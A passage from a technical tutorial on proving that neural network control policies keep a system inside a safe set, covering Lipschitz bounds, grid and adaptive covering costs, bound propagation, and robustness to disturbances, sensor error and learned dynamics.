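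Later work mostly reduces the computation needed. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) also reviews ECLipsE, which in experiments gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and EP-LipSDP, which keeps LipSDP's optimal bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rates these methods as much less scalable than the product of norms. This matters little for a policy with a few hundred neurons, because a computation of seconds or minutes can make many checks unnecessary.

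### Local bounds

A certificate needs L_π only on a limited region, so a method that takes the region into account can give a tighter bound. Given the network and a box of states, such a method first uses interval arithmetic to compute, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's input over the box. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if its input stays positive and 0 if it stays negative, so only neurons whose input can change sign have an uncertain slope. For tanh neurons, the input range narrows the interval of possible slopes. Multiplying the weight matrices and slope intervals then bounds every entry of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* instead feeds the slope limits into a semidefinite program.

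In the three-neuron example with thresholds 0, 1 and 2, the neurons have fixed slopes of 1, 0 and 0 on the box [0, 1], and the bound equals the true value, 1. On the box [−1, 3], none of the three slopes is fixed, and the bound is no better than the global one. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation in general becomes uninformative on large regions. The bounds are much better on small regions, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports strict upper bounds that approach the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks.

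Interval arithmetic also treats neurons as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same state. If two neurons both compute relu(x) for x in [0, 1], their difference is zero, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1]. Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions of the state, so that shared terms cancel. It takes more computation per box, and both methods must be rerun for each new box.

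For the tanh example in the previous section, a local bound on the closed loop as a whole is much tighter than the 1.4 given by the composition rule. On [−1, 1] the slope of tanh lies between 0.42 and 1, so a single interval calculation shows that the slope of F lies between 0.8 and 0.974. The upper end is the true Lipschitz constant on this interval.

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) encodes a ReLU policy exactly, using linear constraints and one binary variable per neuron that indicates whether the neuron is active. The encoding needs the same neuron ranges, and tighter ranges let the solver discard more cases. Mixed-integer programming can also compute the Lipschitz constant exactly, but the worst-case running time is exponential.

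### Architectures with a fixed constant

Instead of bounding a finished network, an engineer can choose the constant γ first and train a network that cannot exceed it. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this for both a policy and its Lyapunov function. They write a layer as Uσ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function, and list three ways to give it a constant of at most 1:

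- Spectral normalisation sets U to the identity and divides a freely trained matrix by its spectral norm.
- Orthogonal layers also set U to the identity, but choose W so that WᵀW or WWᵀ is the identity, which makes all its singular values 1.
- Sandwich layers set U = √2 AᵀΨ and W = √2 Ψ⁻¹B, where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and AAᵀ + BBᵀ is the identity.

Scaling both the network's input and its final layer by √γ then gives a bound of γ for the whole network. The bound requires no computation after training, but training itself takes more computation because each update of an orthogonal or sandwich layer involves the Cayley transform, a formula that contains a matrix inverse.

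The three constructions differ in which functions they can represent. Spectral normalisation with γ = 1 divides each matrix of the two-neuron network for |x| by √2, so the network produces only |x|/2. A sandwich layer can produce |x| itself. If Ψ is the identity, B is the column (1, −1)/√2, and A has first column (1, 1)/√2 and second column zero, the layer's first output is relu(x) + relu(−x). Sandwich layers can do this because they are derived from the LipSDP inequalities rather than from the layer product, which spectral normalisation uses.

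The layer product can still be a useful training constraint. Kuang and colleagues constrained it directly during training, using sine and cosine activations that remove several of the causes of looseness, and got better results than sandwich and other specialised layers on most of their classification tests. Training can reduce the gap between the product and the true constant, but the gap is fixed once training ends.

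Training with spectral normalisation or a Jacobian penalty can limit a network's Lipschitz constant, but doesn't by itself prove a bound on it. Spectral normalisation usually estimates each weight matrix's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Dividing the matrix by this underestimate leaves its norm slightly above 1, so the final weights need a separate check with a method that never underestimates the norm. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) adds a penalty to the training loss of humanoid robot policies whenever the Jacobian exceeds a limit at a sampled observation. This discourages steep policies but doesn't rule them out, even at the sampled observations.

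### Sampled ratios

The largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled pairs is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can show that a claimed constant is too small but not that it is large enough. For example, 10,000 pairs drawn independently from the earlier ranges have about a 0.1% chance of hitting the car network's one-centimetre patch.

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) monitor a robot arm's policy with a second network, Q, which scores state-action pairs and triggers a correction when the score turns negative. They give a theoretical bound of 2.5 on Q's Lipschitz constant. They then sampled 10,000 pairs with small perturbations, found that the largest ratio of output change to input change was 2.31, and concluded that this confirmed the bound. The sample only shows that the constant is at least 2.31, which is equally consistent with a true value of 3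 or 30.

The network's design would have to establish the figure of 2.5, but the sample conflicts with the reported design. Ahmed and Begum say that they normalised every layer to a spectral norm of 1. Their activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, has a slope of at most 1, so the product of norms is 1 and no pair should give a ratio above 1. The sample contains a ratio of 2.31. A scale factor elsewhere in the network or inexact normalisation could explain the difference, but a verifier would have to find the cause and include it in the bound.

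Sampling is also weak when there are many inputs, and Q has 157. Suppose a linear function of 157 inputs has constant L, and we test it with 10,000 perturbations in uniformly random directions. Few of them point near the steepest direction, so the largest ratio will typically be only about 0.3L. If Ahmed and Begum chose directions this way, the true constant could easily be several times 2.31. They nevertheless use 2.31 as an upper bound when they argue that small errors in rendered images can't suddenly flip the safety classification, though they describe their safe set as empirical and claim no formal invariance. Even a valid bound on Q would not give L_π, because the policy is a different network.

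Statistical estimators are meant to correct the shortfall. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2020) treats the sampled ratios as draws from a distribution whose upper end is the true constant. It fits a smooth density to the ratios and uses the largest value at which the density still exceeds a small threshold as the estimate. Smoothing extends the density beyond the largest observed ratio, so the estimate can exceed the true constant. The paper reports that it did so in all 100 runs on each of five one-dimensional test functions. For one function with a true constant of 3.14, the estimates from 100 data points averaged 3.36.

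Their theory is weaker than those results suggest. It assumes that the samples are uniformly random, that the sampled region contains the function's steepest part, and that the function is twice continuously differentiable, which a ReLU network is not. Under these assumptions, they prove that the largest sampled ratio comes close to the true constant with high probability as the number of samples grows. They don't prove that the smoothed estimate exceeds the constant. The number of samples needed for a relative error δ in n dimensions scales as 1/δ^(2n−1). For δ = 0.1, this factor is 10³ in two dimensions and 10¹¹ in six.

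Chakrabarty and colleagues developed the estimator for unknown physical dynamics, where there are no weights to inspect and some statistical assumption is hard to avoid. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained policy doesn't require such an assumption, because even the crude product of its weight matrices' norms gives a valid bound.

### Small constants and control authority

For a given slack in the barrier condition, a smaller L_π means fewer checks, but the policy must react strongly enough to keep the system in S. In the running example the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u and S = [−1, 1]. At x = 1 the policy needs u ≤ −1, and at x = −1 it needs u ≥ 1. The action must therefore change by at least 2 over a distance of 2, so no policy with L_π below 1 can keep S invariant.

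Linear policies u = −kx show what happens on either side of the best range. Here L_π = k, the composed constant is 1.1 + 0.1k, and the slack is the smallest margin on S with α = 1:

| k = L_π | Slack | Composed L_F | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.01 | 1.19 | no proof possible |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 3.10 | 22 |

Lowering the Lipschitz constant L_π from 10 to 1.1 makes the proof harder, because the margin shrinks much faster than the constant. At k = 20 the policy overcorrects, and both the constant and the margin are unfavourable. An engineer who limits L_π during training should therefore also monitor the margin.

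The same tension appears in real designs. Wei and colleagues accept that Lipschitz networks are less expressive than unconstrained ones and suggest a larger γ for the policy where the limit is too restrictive. Ahmed and Begum found that Q underfitted with limits below 2.0. In He and Nakamura's robots, the policy sets target positions for the joints and a spring-like controller pulls the joints towards them. As the limit on the policy's Jacobian tightens, the robot's effective stiffness approaches that of the controller, so the policy loses the ability to make the robot softer. He and Nakamura therefore constrain the stiffness directly, with a different limit in each direction.

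### Clipping and discontinuous policies

Actuators have limits, so software usually clips each action to an allowed range. Clipping never increases the distance between two actions, so any valid L_π remains valid. It also caps the difference between any two actions at the width of the range, which helps when L_π is large. Schwan and colleagues write clipping as two additional ReLU operations, so exact solvers can treat it as part of the network.

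The certificate must use the clipped policy, because clipping can remove the control authority that the proof relies on. With k = 20, the policy outputs u = −20 at x = 1, and the unclipped closed loop passes with 22 checks. If the actuator can deliver only −0.9, the next state is 1.1 − 0.09 = 1.01, which is outside S.

Some policies have no finite Lipschitz constant. A policy that picks the highest-scoring option from a list or switches between networks can jump from one action to another between arbitrarily close states. In the running example, a policy with u = −2 for x ≥ 0 and u = 2 for x < 0 jumps by 4 at zero, so no L_π satisfies the definition. S is still forward-invariant because every successor lies within 0.9 of zero.

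We can prove this by checking the two halves of S separately. With the action held fixed, the next state changes by 1.1 per unit of x. At x = 0.5, the next state is 0.35 and the margin is 0.65, which exceeds the required 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. By symmetry, the check also passes at −0.5, so two checks cover S. With more state variables, the boundary between actions may cut through the ball around a checked state. The margin at that state must then be large enough for every action the policy can take inside the ball.

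Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the policy Lipschitz but greatly increases the number of states to check. A ramp of width 0.01 gives L_π = 400 and a composed constant of 41.1, and the single-constant check then needs 400 states instead of two. In continuous time, a jump also violates the Lipschitz assumption under which Nagumo's theorem guarantees that every solution stays in the set.

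## Which states to check and what the check costs

The amount of computation a covering proof needs depends on how much space the neighbourhoods of the checked states must cover. In continuous time they only have to cover the boundary of S, but in discrete time they have to cover nearly all of S.

### Boundary and interior

By Nagumo's theorem, a continuous-time proof may check the boundary alone, whereas a discrete step can jump over it.

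In the running example, the next state, 1.1x + 0.1u, comes from following the differential equation ẋ = x + u in a straight line for 0.1 seconds. Suppose the policy u = −3 tanh(x) has a defect between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, where its output climbs to 6 at x = 0.5 and then falls back. In continuous time, S = [−1, 1] is still invariant, because the velocity at x = 1 is still 1 − 2.28 = −1.28, which points inward, and by symmetry the velocity at −1 also points inward. A state that starts at 0.5 moves right and comes to rest just short of 0.55. In discrete time, the same state goes to 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15, which is outside S, and checking only the two endpoints would not reveal this.

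A discrete-time proof with α = 1 can still skip states too deep inside S to leave in one step. If no step is longer than m, only states within m of the boundary need checking. The policy without the defect always has |u| < 3, so each step is shorter than 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and we can skip the states between −0.6 and 0.6, which make up 60% of the interval. If we put n copies of the system side by side, S becomes the cube [−1, 1]^n, and the states we can skip fill 0.6^n of it. That is 36% for n = 2 but less than 5% for n = 6, because almost all of a high-dimensional cube lies near its boundary.

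### Counting grid points

The simplest way to cover S is to divide it into equal cubes and check their centres. The corners of a cube with side s lie s√n/2 from its centre, so a covering radius ε allows a spacing of 2ε/√n. The cube [−1, 1]^n therefore needs √n/ε points along each axis, rounded up. For ε = 0.05:

| Dimensions | Points per axis | Whole cube | Boundary only | Whole cube at 10 million checks per second |
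|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 841 | 80 | under 0.1 milliseconds |
| 4 | 40 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 0.3 seconds |
| 6 | 49 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 23 minutes |
| 8 | 57 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 129 days |
| 10 | 64 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | about 3,700 years |

Checking only the boundary lowers the dimension of the grid by one, but an n-dimensional cube has 2n faces to cover. In six dimensions, the grid is only six times smaller.

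Since ε can be at most the smallest margin divided by L_r, a method that halves L_r doubles the largest allowed ε and reduces the number of grid points by a factor of 2^n, or 64 in six dimensions.

The choice of norm can matter even more. The factor √n comes from measuring distance in the Euclidean norm. Measuring it as the largest change in any coordinate removes that factor, so the spacing can be 2ε. The Lipschitz constant can be up to √n times larger in that norm, which would cancel the gain, but the increase is often smaller. For six copies of the running system with h(x) = 1 − max|x_i|, the composed constant is 1.4 in both norms. The check then passes with four cells per axis (4,096 in total) in the largest-coordinate norm, but needs 20 per axis (64 million in total) in the Euclidean norm.

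Even 4,096 evaluations are more than we need here. The six copies don't interact, so checking one of them with four evaluations would be enough. A grid over the full state space doesn't use such structure.

### Splitting cells where the check fails

A uniform grid uses the same spacing everywhere, although the margin is usually large in some parts of S and small in others. Adaptive splitting starts with large cells and divides only those that fail:

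1. Start with one box that contains S.
2. For each box, compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. With a Lipschitz constant, this is the margin at the centre minus L_r times the distance from the centre to a corner.
3. If the bound is non-negative, accept the box. If the centre lies in S and its margin is negative, stop and report a violation.
4. Otherwise split the box in half along its longest side, discard any half that lies entirely outside S, and return to step 2.

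Splitting the longest side prevents the boxes from becoming thin slivers, which have distant corners for their volume.

In the running example with the loose constant of 3, a uniform grid needed 16 cells. The box [−1, 1] fails, and so do its two halves. At the next level, [0, 0.5] passes, with a margin of 0.7985 at its centre against a required 0.75, while [0.5, 1] fails. After two more rounds of splitting, [0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.875] and [0.875, 1] also pass. With their mirror images, the passing boxes cover S with eight boxes in total. The procedure made 15 evaluations, counting those that failed, so in one dimension it needs almost as many as a uniform grid of the right size, but it does not require knowing that size beforehand.

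For this system, adaptive splitting doesn't save more in higher dimensions. With six copies and the largest-coordinate norm, a uniform grid needs 16⁶, or 16.8 million, cells, while adaptive splitting that halves every axis at once ends with 13.8 million. The margin is smallest near the boundary of S, where most of a six-dimensional cube's volume lies. Adaptive splitting helps much more when the small margins are confined to a small region, or when the bound gets tighter on small boxes.

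### Tighter bounds on each cell

A single Lipschitz constant for all of S is the crudest way to carry out step 2. A verifier can instead compute a separate bound for each box.

Interval arithmetic bounds the next state directly. On a box [a, b], the next state is at most 1.1b − 0.3 tanh(a). For all of S, this bound is 1.1 + 0.2285 = 1.3285, which fails the check because the calculation uses x = 1 in the first term and x = −1 in the second. On [0.5, 1] the mismatch is smaller, and the bound of 1.1 − 0.1386 = 0.9614 passes. Four boxes of width 0.5 cover S, the same number as with the composed Lipschitz constant.

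Linear bounds avoid most of this mismatch. The line 0.81x − 0.06 lies below tanh(x) on all of [−1, 1], so

F(x) ≤ 1.1x − 0.3(0.81x − 0.06) = 0.857x + 0.018 ≤ 0.875.

By symmetry, F(x) ≥ −0.875, so a single box is enough to prove that S is invariant. CROWN, a widely used verifier, automates linear bound propagation for whole networks.

A third option is a Taylor expansion around the centre of the box, which Wei and colleagues use to verify their Lipschitz-constrained networks. For a smooth function g on a box with centre c and half-widths v_i, their first-order bound is

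g(x) ≥ g(c) − Σ |∂g/∂x_i(c)| v_i − ½ H ‖v‖²,

where H bounds the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. In the running example take g = 1 − F, with c = 0 and v = 1. The slope of F at zero is 0.8 and its second derivative never exceeds 0.231, so the bound is 1 − 0.8 − 0.116 = 0.084. Again one box suffices. The Lipschitz bound on the same box is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The Taylor bound is tighter because it uses the slope of the closed loop as a whole.

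The uncertain part of the Taylor bound shrinks with the square of the box size, so far fewer splits are needed than with a Lipschitz bound. Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits on the number of boxes required to find a function's minimum to within a tolerance δ. For n states, the limit grows as 1/δ^n with Lipschitz bounds and as 1/δ^(n/2) with first-order Taylor bounds, which is still exponential in n. For four states, a cube of volume 1, both constants equal to 1 and δ = 0.001, the limits are 1.6 × 10¹³ boxes with Lipschitz bounds and 1.6 × 10⁷ with Taylor bounds.

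### Covering a curved boundary

The boundary of a learned safe set is usually curved, and the points of a regular grid will almost never lie exactly on it. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, solved this for neural policies in continuous time. Their safe set contains the states with V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c, where the matrix P comes from training together with the policy. They lay a grid with spacing r over the state space and keep the points for which

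(√c − ½√n r√λ)² ≤ V(x) ≤ (√c + ½√n r√λ)²,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. Moving a distance d changes √V by at most d√λ, and the nearest grid point to any state is at most ½√n r away. The kept points therefore include one within r/2, in every coordinate, of each boundary state. A random sample of boundary states would not guarantee this.

CROWN then bounds the rate of change of V over the box around each kept point. If this rate is never positive, the velocity never points out of the set. Huang and colleagues considered Lipschitz bounds for this step but found them often intractable or too loose to be useful with general dynamics.

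The method was tested on a model of a segway with three state variables: tilt, speed and tilt rate. With a grid spacing of 0.01, certification took 3.1 seconds on a desktop processor. A certificate that holds when each of 11 constants in the dynamics may be off by up to 2% took 3,285 seconds, about a thousand times longer, because each uncertain constant acts as another dimension to cover.

The calculation was feasible only because the refinement was selective. The first pass used a state spacing of 0.005 and split four of the 11 parameter ranges, giving 128 combinations per grid point. The second pass used a spacing of 0.0025 and 1,024 combinations, but only around the states that had failed. Splitting all 11 ranges into four parts would have given 4.2 million combinations per grid point.

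The choice of states also mattered in training. When Huang and colleagues drew training states uniformly, 90% of the test trajectories stayed in the set under the nominal model, and they couldn't certify the policy. When they concentrated the training states on the boundary, all the trajectories stayed in the set, and they could certify the policy under the nominal model.

They also applied the framework to image classification and compared a Lipschitz check with CROWN. On CIFAR-10, with 41 million sampled states for both methods, the Lipschitz check certified 33% of the test images in 2.8 seconds, and CROWN certified 42% in 240 seconds. With 5.5 million samples, the Lipschitz check certified 27%, and with 370,000 it certified none. These networks had a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, which favours the Lipschitz check, so the comparison may not carry over to an ordinary control policy.

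### Bounding whole faces

If a bound is tight enough, one calculation can cover an entire face of S, and the number of grid points no longer matters. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces. In continuous time, it is forward-invariant if the velocity component perpendicular to each face never points outward anywhere on that face. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, compute the 2n bounds with CROWN and interval methods. These bounds form the velocity of a larger system with two coordinates per state variable, one for each of the two opposite faces. Invariance then follows from the signs of this velocity at the single point that represents the box. Each sign comes from a bound over all the states on one face, so the method still covers the entire boundary.

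Boxes are a poor fit for mechanical systems. Let x₁ be a position and x₂ its velocity. At the corner (1, 1) of the box [−1, 1]², the position increases at rate 1 whatever force the controller applies, so no policy can make the box invariant. The constraint d ≥ 0 fails for the car in the same way. The remedy is to cut off the bad corners with the extra constraint −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which turns the box into a polytope with six faces. Harapanahalli and Coogan use the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ as an example, and three short checks prove invariance:

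- Where x₁ = 1, the extra constraint gives x₂ ≤ 0, so the position does not increase.
- Where x₂ = 1, it gives −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0, so the velocity changes at a rate of −2x₁ − 3 ≤ −1.
- Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at a rate of −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The opposite faces follow by symmetry. The first check would fail if the calculation ignored the extra constraint and let x₂ range up to 1. Harapanahalli and Coogan treat x₁ + x₂ as a third coordinate, which turns the polytope back into a box. They then use the relation between the coordinates to narrow the range on each face. Their bound for the third check is −4/3 instead of the exact −2, but the check depends only on the sign.

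The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every training step. For the segway with the same 2% uncertainties, Harapanahalli and Coogan trained and certified a policy in 150 seconds, including 139 seconds to compile the program. They list 2,758 seconds for the FI-ODE method. Run time alone is not a fair comparison, however, because their certified set is about a hundred times smaller than FI-ODE's, with a volume of 0.0015 against 0.158. They suspect the set is smaller because they fixed the shape of the polytope beforehand, while FI-ODE adapts the shape of its set during training.

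Their second experiment, a line of 28 vehicles, has 56 state variables, so a grid with even two points per axis would have 7 × 10¹⁶ points. Training with the check at every step took 1,040 seconds, after eight minutes of setup. Going from 8 to 56 states made each training step about 86 times slower, roughly quadratic growth. However, the vehicles are simple because each one's acceleration is its own command, smoothly capped at 10, with a 10% disturbance. Where the dynamics are more strongly nonlinear, one bound per face may be too loose to have the right sign. The engineer would then have to split the faces, and the computation would again grow exponentially with the number of states.

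In discrete time, the proof must bound the next state over the whole polytope, not just its faces, for the same reason as before. The one-box proofs for the running example do this. The whole polytope is a larger region than its faces, so the bound tends to be looser.

### Searching the interior

Wei and colleagues combine adaptive splitting with their Taylor bounds. They learn a function V that decreases along trajectories, and a set V ≤ c from which the system can't escape. They verify the decrease throughout this set except in a small ball around the resting point. With one GPU and a two-layer network for V, the check took:

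| System | State variables | Taylor bounds | Lipschitz bounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 1.3 seconds | not reported |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds | over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 minutes | not reported |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | over 12 hours |

The Lipschitz bounds were faster for the pendulum, since each takes less computation and two dimensions need few boxes. They were already impractical with four state variables. Going from six to eight variables multiplied the verification time by almost 70, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that verification by splitting eventually becomes intractable as the dimension grows.

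For the same robot arm, verifying that V is positive took only nine seconds. One likely reason the decrease condition took longer to check is that it also contains the policy, a ReLU network with kinks. V is smooth, so the Taylor bounds apply to it in full, but the policy enters the bound through its Lipschitz constant. That part of the error shrinks only in proportion to the size of the box, so the better worst-case limit does not hold for the decrease check.

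Proving invariance alone would have taken less time, because in continuous time V only has to decrease on the boundary of the set. The proof of invariance by Wei and colleagues uses only that condition. Checking the interior as well proves that the system also approaches the resting point. A discrete-time certificate requires checking the interior, so their times are a better guide to that case.

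The procedure reports success if every lower bound is non-negative, or if the upper and lower bounds on the minimum come within 10⁻⁶ of each other without revealing a violation. In the second case, the minimum might be as low as −10⁻⁶. For the robot arm, the required rate of decrease is 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the resting point, and the excluded ball has a radius of 0.24. Just outside the ball, the required rate is therefore 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than the tolerance, so V could be increasing slightly and the check would still succeed. The pendulum does not have this problem because its required rate is at least 0.006. A tolerance well below the required rate would fix the problem but require more splitting.

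The level c must be low enough that the set V ≤ c does not touch the edge of the box of states in which the verifier works, because nothing is proved beyond that edge. Wei and colleagues take c to be the smallest value of V at sampled points on the edge. The true minimum may be lower, and then the set reaches the edge and a trajectory could leave there. The three conditions they verify (V is positive, V decreases, and the set contains the small ball) don't rule this out. Using the same procedure to verify that V is greater than c on the faces of the box would rule it out, with much less computation than the decrease check.

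### Balls around training trajectories

Some training methods produce simulated trajectories whose states, it seems, could be checked instead of a grid. Differentiable predictive control, for example, simulates the closed loop for a fixed number of steps and adjusts the policy by differentiating the total cost through the simulation. The barrier condition holds in a ball of radius r(x_i)/L_r around each simulated state x_i with a positive margin. In high dimensions these balls cover only the parts of S that the system visits, which may be all the engineer cares about.

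With α = 1, each ball proves only that a state inside it will still be in S after one step. For example, a two-step simulation of the unsafe policy u = +3 tanh(x), with constant 1.4, starts at x = 0.5 and reaches 0.689 and then 0.937, all inside S. The first state has a margin of 0.311 and a ball of radius 0.222, and the second has a margin of 0.063 and a ball of radius 0.045. Both balls are valid, but the next state after 0.937 is 1.25, so the system leaves S on the third step. The induction that would prove safety for all time fails at 0.937 because that state lies in neither ball.

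To prove invariance, we have to replace S by the union of the balls and show that every successor lands back in that union. The successors of a ball with radius ρ around x_i lie within L_F ρ of F(x_i), so the ball of radius L_F ρ around F(x_i) has to lie in the union too. In the running example, the largest ρ that the margin permits gives L_F ρ = r(x_i), which is the distance from F(x_i) to the edge of S, so the union would have to extend all the way to the edge. Smaller balls are easier to fit. The simplest arrangement is for each ball on the trajectory to contain the successors of the one before, but then the radius must grow by a factor of L_F at every step, or 29-fold in ten steps with L_F = 1.4. The successors of the last ball also have to land in the union, which usually means including a region around the resting point that has its own certificate. Trajectory balls can therefore extend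 an existing certificate, but a trajectory of finite length rarely yields one by itself.

If the check of S fails, the same test can still find an invariant set inside S. The procedure divides S into cells and bounds the successors of each. It removes every cell that may have a successor outside S, then repeatedly removes any cell that may have a successor in a removed cell, until no more qualify. If any cells remain, their union is forward-invariant.

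For the policy with the defect at 0.5, ten cells of width 0.2 cover [−1, 1]. The first round removes [0.4, 0.6], which contains the state that jumps to 1.15. The successors of [0.6, 0.8] lie between 0.499 and 0.681, so some land in the removed cell and the second round removes [0.6, 0.8]. The successors of [0.8, 1] lie between 0.681 and 0.872, so the third round removes that cell as well, although every state in it satisfied the one-step check. The remaining set is [−1, 0.4]. The cell at its upper end, [0.2, 0.4], has successors between 0.161 and 0.326, so the set is forward-invariant and the procedure stops.

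## Assumptions about the model, disturbances, sensors, timing and arithmetic

The proofs so far concern the model F. A real machine's next state will differ from F(x) because the model is inexact, loads and wind vary, the policy acts on a measured state instead of the true one, and its computer rounds numbers. A certificate still covers the real machine if an engineer can bound these differences and the margin at every checked state is large enough to absorb them.

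### The robust inequality

Suppose the policy receives a state estimate x̂ that lies within ē of the true state x. Let w stand for every other difference between the real next state and the model's, and suppose ‖w‖ ≤ w̄. The real next state is then

x⁺ = f(x, π(x̂)) + w.

The estimation error changes the action by at most L_π ē, which moves the next state by at most L_fu L_π ē. Hence

‖x⁺ − F(x)‖ ≤ w̄ + L_fu L_π ē,

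and h(x⁺) can be lower than h(F(x)) by at most L_h times this distance. With α = 1, the proof has to show that h(x⁺) ≥ 0. For a checked state x_i within ε of x,

h(x⁺) ≥ h(F(x)) − L_h(w̄ + L_fu L_π ē)
≥ h(F(x_i)) − L_r ε − L_h(w̄ + L_fu L_π ē).

The check at each x_i is therefore

h(F(x_i)) ≥ L_r ε + L_h(w̄ + L_fu L_π ē).

If it passes at every checked state, the induction works as before. The errors may take their worst values at every step, and they don't have to be random or constant. They don't accumulate, because the induction starts each step from an arbitrary state in S.

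With sensor error, L_π and L_h must hold on slightly larger regions than in the nominal theorem. L_π must also hold up to ē outside S, where the estimate may lie, and L_h must hold on the larger set of possible successors. The certificate applies only if the true initial state is in S. An estimate x̂₀ in S doesn't guarantee this, but the condition h(x̂₀) ≥ L_h ē does.

In the tanh example with 16 cells and the composed constant 1.4, the smallest margin is 0.1890 and L_r ε is 0.0875. Here L_h = 1 and L_fu L_π = 0.3, so the check passes if

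w̄ + 0.3ē ≤ 0.1015.

A sensor error of 0.1 uses 0.03 of this budget and leaves 0.0715 for w̄.

A larger budget requires a finer grid. With a perfect sensor, four cells are enough for w̄ = 0.015, but w̄ = 0.1 takes 16 cells and w̄ = 0.12 takes 51. In six dimensions, going from four to 16 cells per axis multiplies the number of checks by 4,096. No grid can certify w̄ above 0.1285, the policy's true slack at the edge of S. Choosing a different interval hardly helps, because the slack of [−s, s] is 0.3 tanh(s) − 0.1s, which never exceeds about 0.130. Certifying a w̄ above that requires changing the policy.

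Tightening the bound on the sensor term takes less computation than refining the grid. The factor 0.3 comes from the policy's steepest slope, which occurs at x = 0, but the margin is smallest near the edge. For the outermost cell, [0.875, 1], the estimates lie between 0.775 and 1.1, where the slope is at most 1.73 instead of 3. A sensor error of 0.1 then takes up 0.017 of the margin and leaves 0.084 for w̄.

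### A weakened actuator

If the actuator delivers only a fraction c of each commanded action, the next state becomes 1.1x − 0.3c tanh(x). From x = 1, the next state is in S only if 1.1 − 0.2285c ≤ 1, so S is no longer forward-invariant if the actuator delivers less than about 44% of the command.

The missing action is at most 2.285(1 − c), which moves the next state by at most 0.2285(1 − c). With a perfect sensor and no other error, the robust inequality's budget of 0.1015 covers this down to c = 0.56. For c between 0.44 and 0.56, S is still invariant, but the 16-cell certificate doesn't prove it. An engineer who knows the actuator's real strength can put it into F and rerun the check instead of treating the loss as unknown.

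This failure is hard to notice in tests. At 40%, the state 1 moves only to 1.0086. Only states more than about 0.79 from the origin drift away. Closer states still settle at zero, so test runs that start near the centre of S would look normal.

### Treating mismatch as a disturbance

In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) build the same kind of margin into training. Their certificate function V is low at the starting states and high at unsafe ones, and the policy must lower it at every step until the system reaches a goal. They require V to fall by a fixed amount at every state within δ of the predicted next state. They prove that an extra decrease of Lδ at the predicted state is enough to guarantee this, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V. If V falls by ε_r at the predicted state, it falls by at least ε_r − Lδ at every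 state within δ of it. In the notation used here, Lδ is L_h w̄.

The largest perturbation that such a certificate can tolerate is just under ε_r/L. Wang and colleagues therefore tried training for a larger decrease ε_r and for a smaller constant L. They also tried searching for the worst perturbation around each predicted state, though such a search can fail to find the worst one. On an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task, their methods increased the certified perturbation by up to 4.6 times over a baseline, and the success rate under strong perturbations by up to 2.4 times.

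Sensor noise is one of the things that can perturb the next state. For a trained policy, the size of that perturbation depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant, L_π. With the earlier linear policy u = −20x, a sensor error of 0.1 moves the next state by 0.2, which exceeds every margin in that example.

A single bound w̄ for all of S can be larger than necessary in parts of S. In continuous time, Wei and colleagues let the disturbance bound depend on the state and use a matrix G to specify which state variables the disturbance directly affects. Gusts, for example, change a drone's velocity directly but its position only through the velocity. The worst disturbance then adds ‖∇V(x)G‖ times the local bound to the rate of change of V. A discrete-time check can similarly use, at each x_i, the largest disturbance possible within ε of x_i. This does not help in the actuator example, because the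 missing action is largest at the edge of S, where the margin is smallest. In both continuous and discrete time, the engineer must know the bound beforehand.

*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) keeps the policy fixed and handles model error first, then estimation error. It transfers a decrease condition from an approximate model to the true dynamics, then accounts for the policy acting on estimated parameters.

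### Learned dynamics

Many robots have no reliable equations of motion, so engineers train a second network f̂ to predict the next state and verify the policy against it. The proof then concerns f̂. It covers the real system only with a proven bound

w̄ ≥ ‖f(x, π(x)) − f̂(x, π(x))‖ for every x in S.

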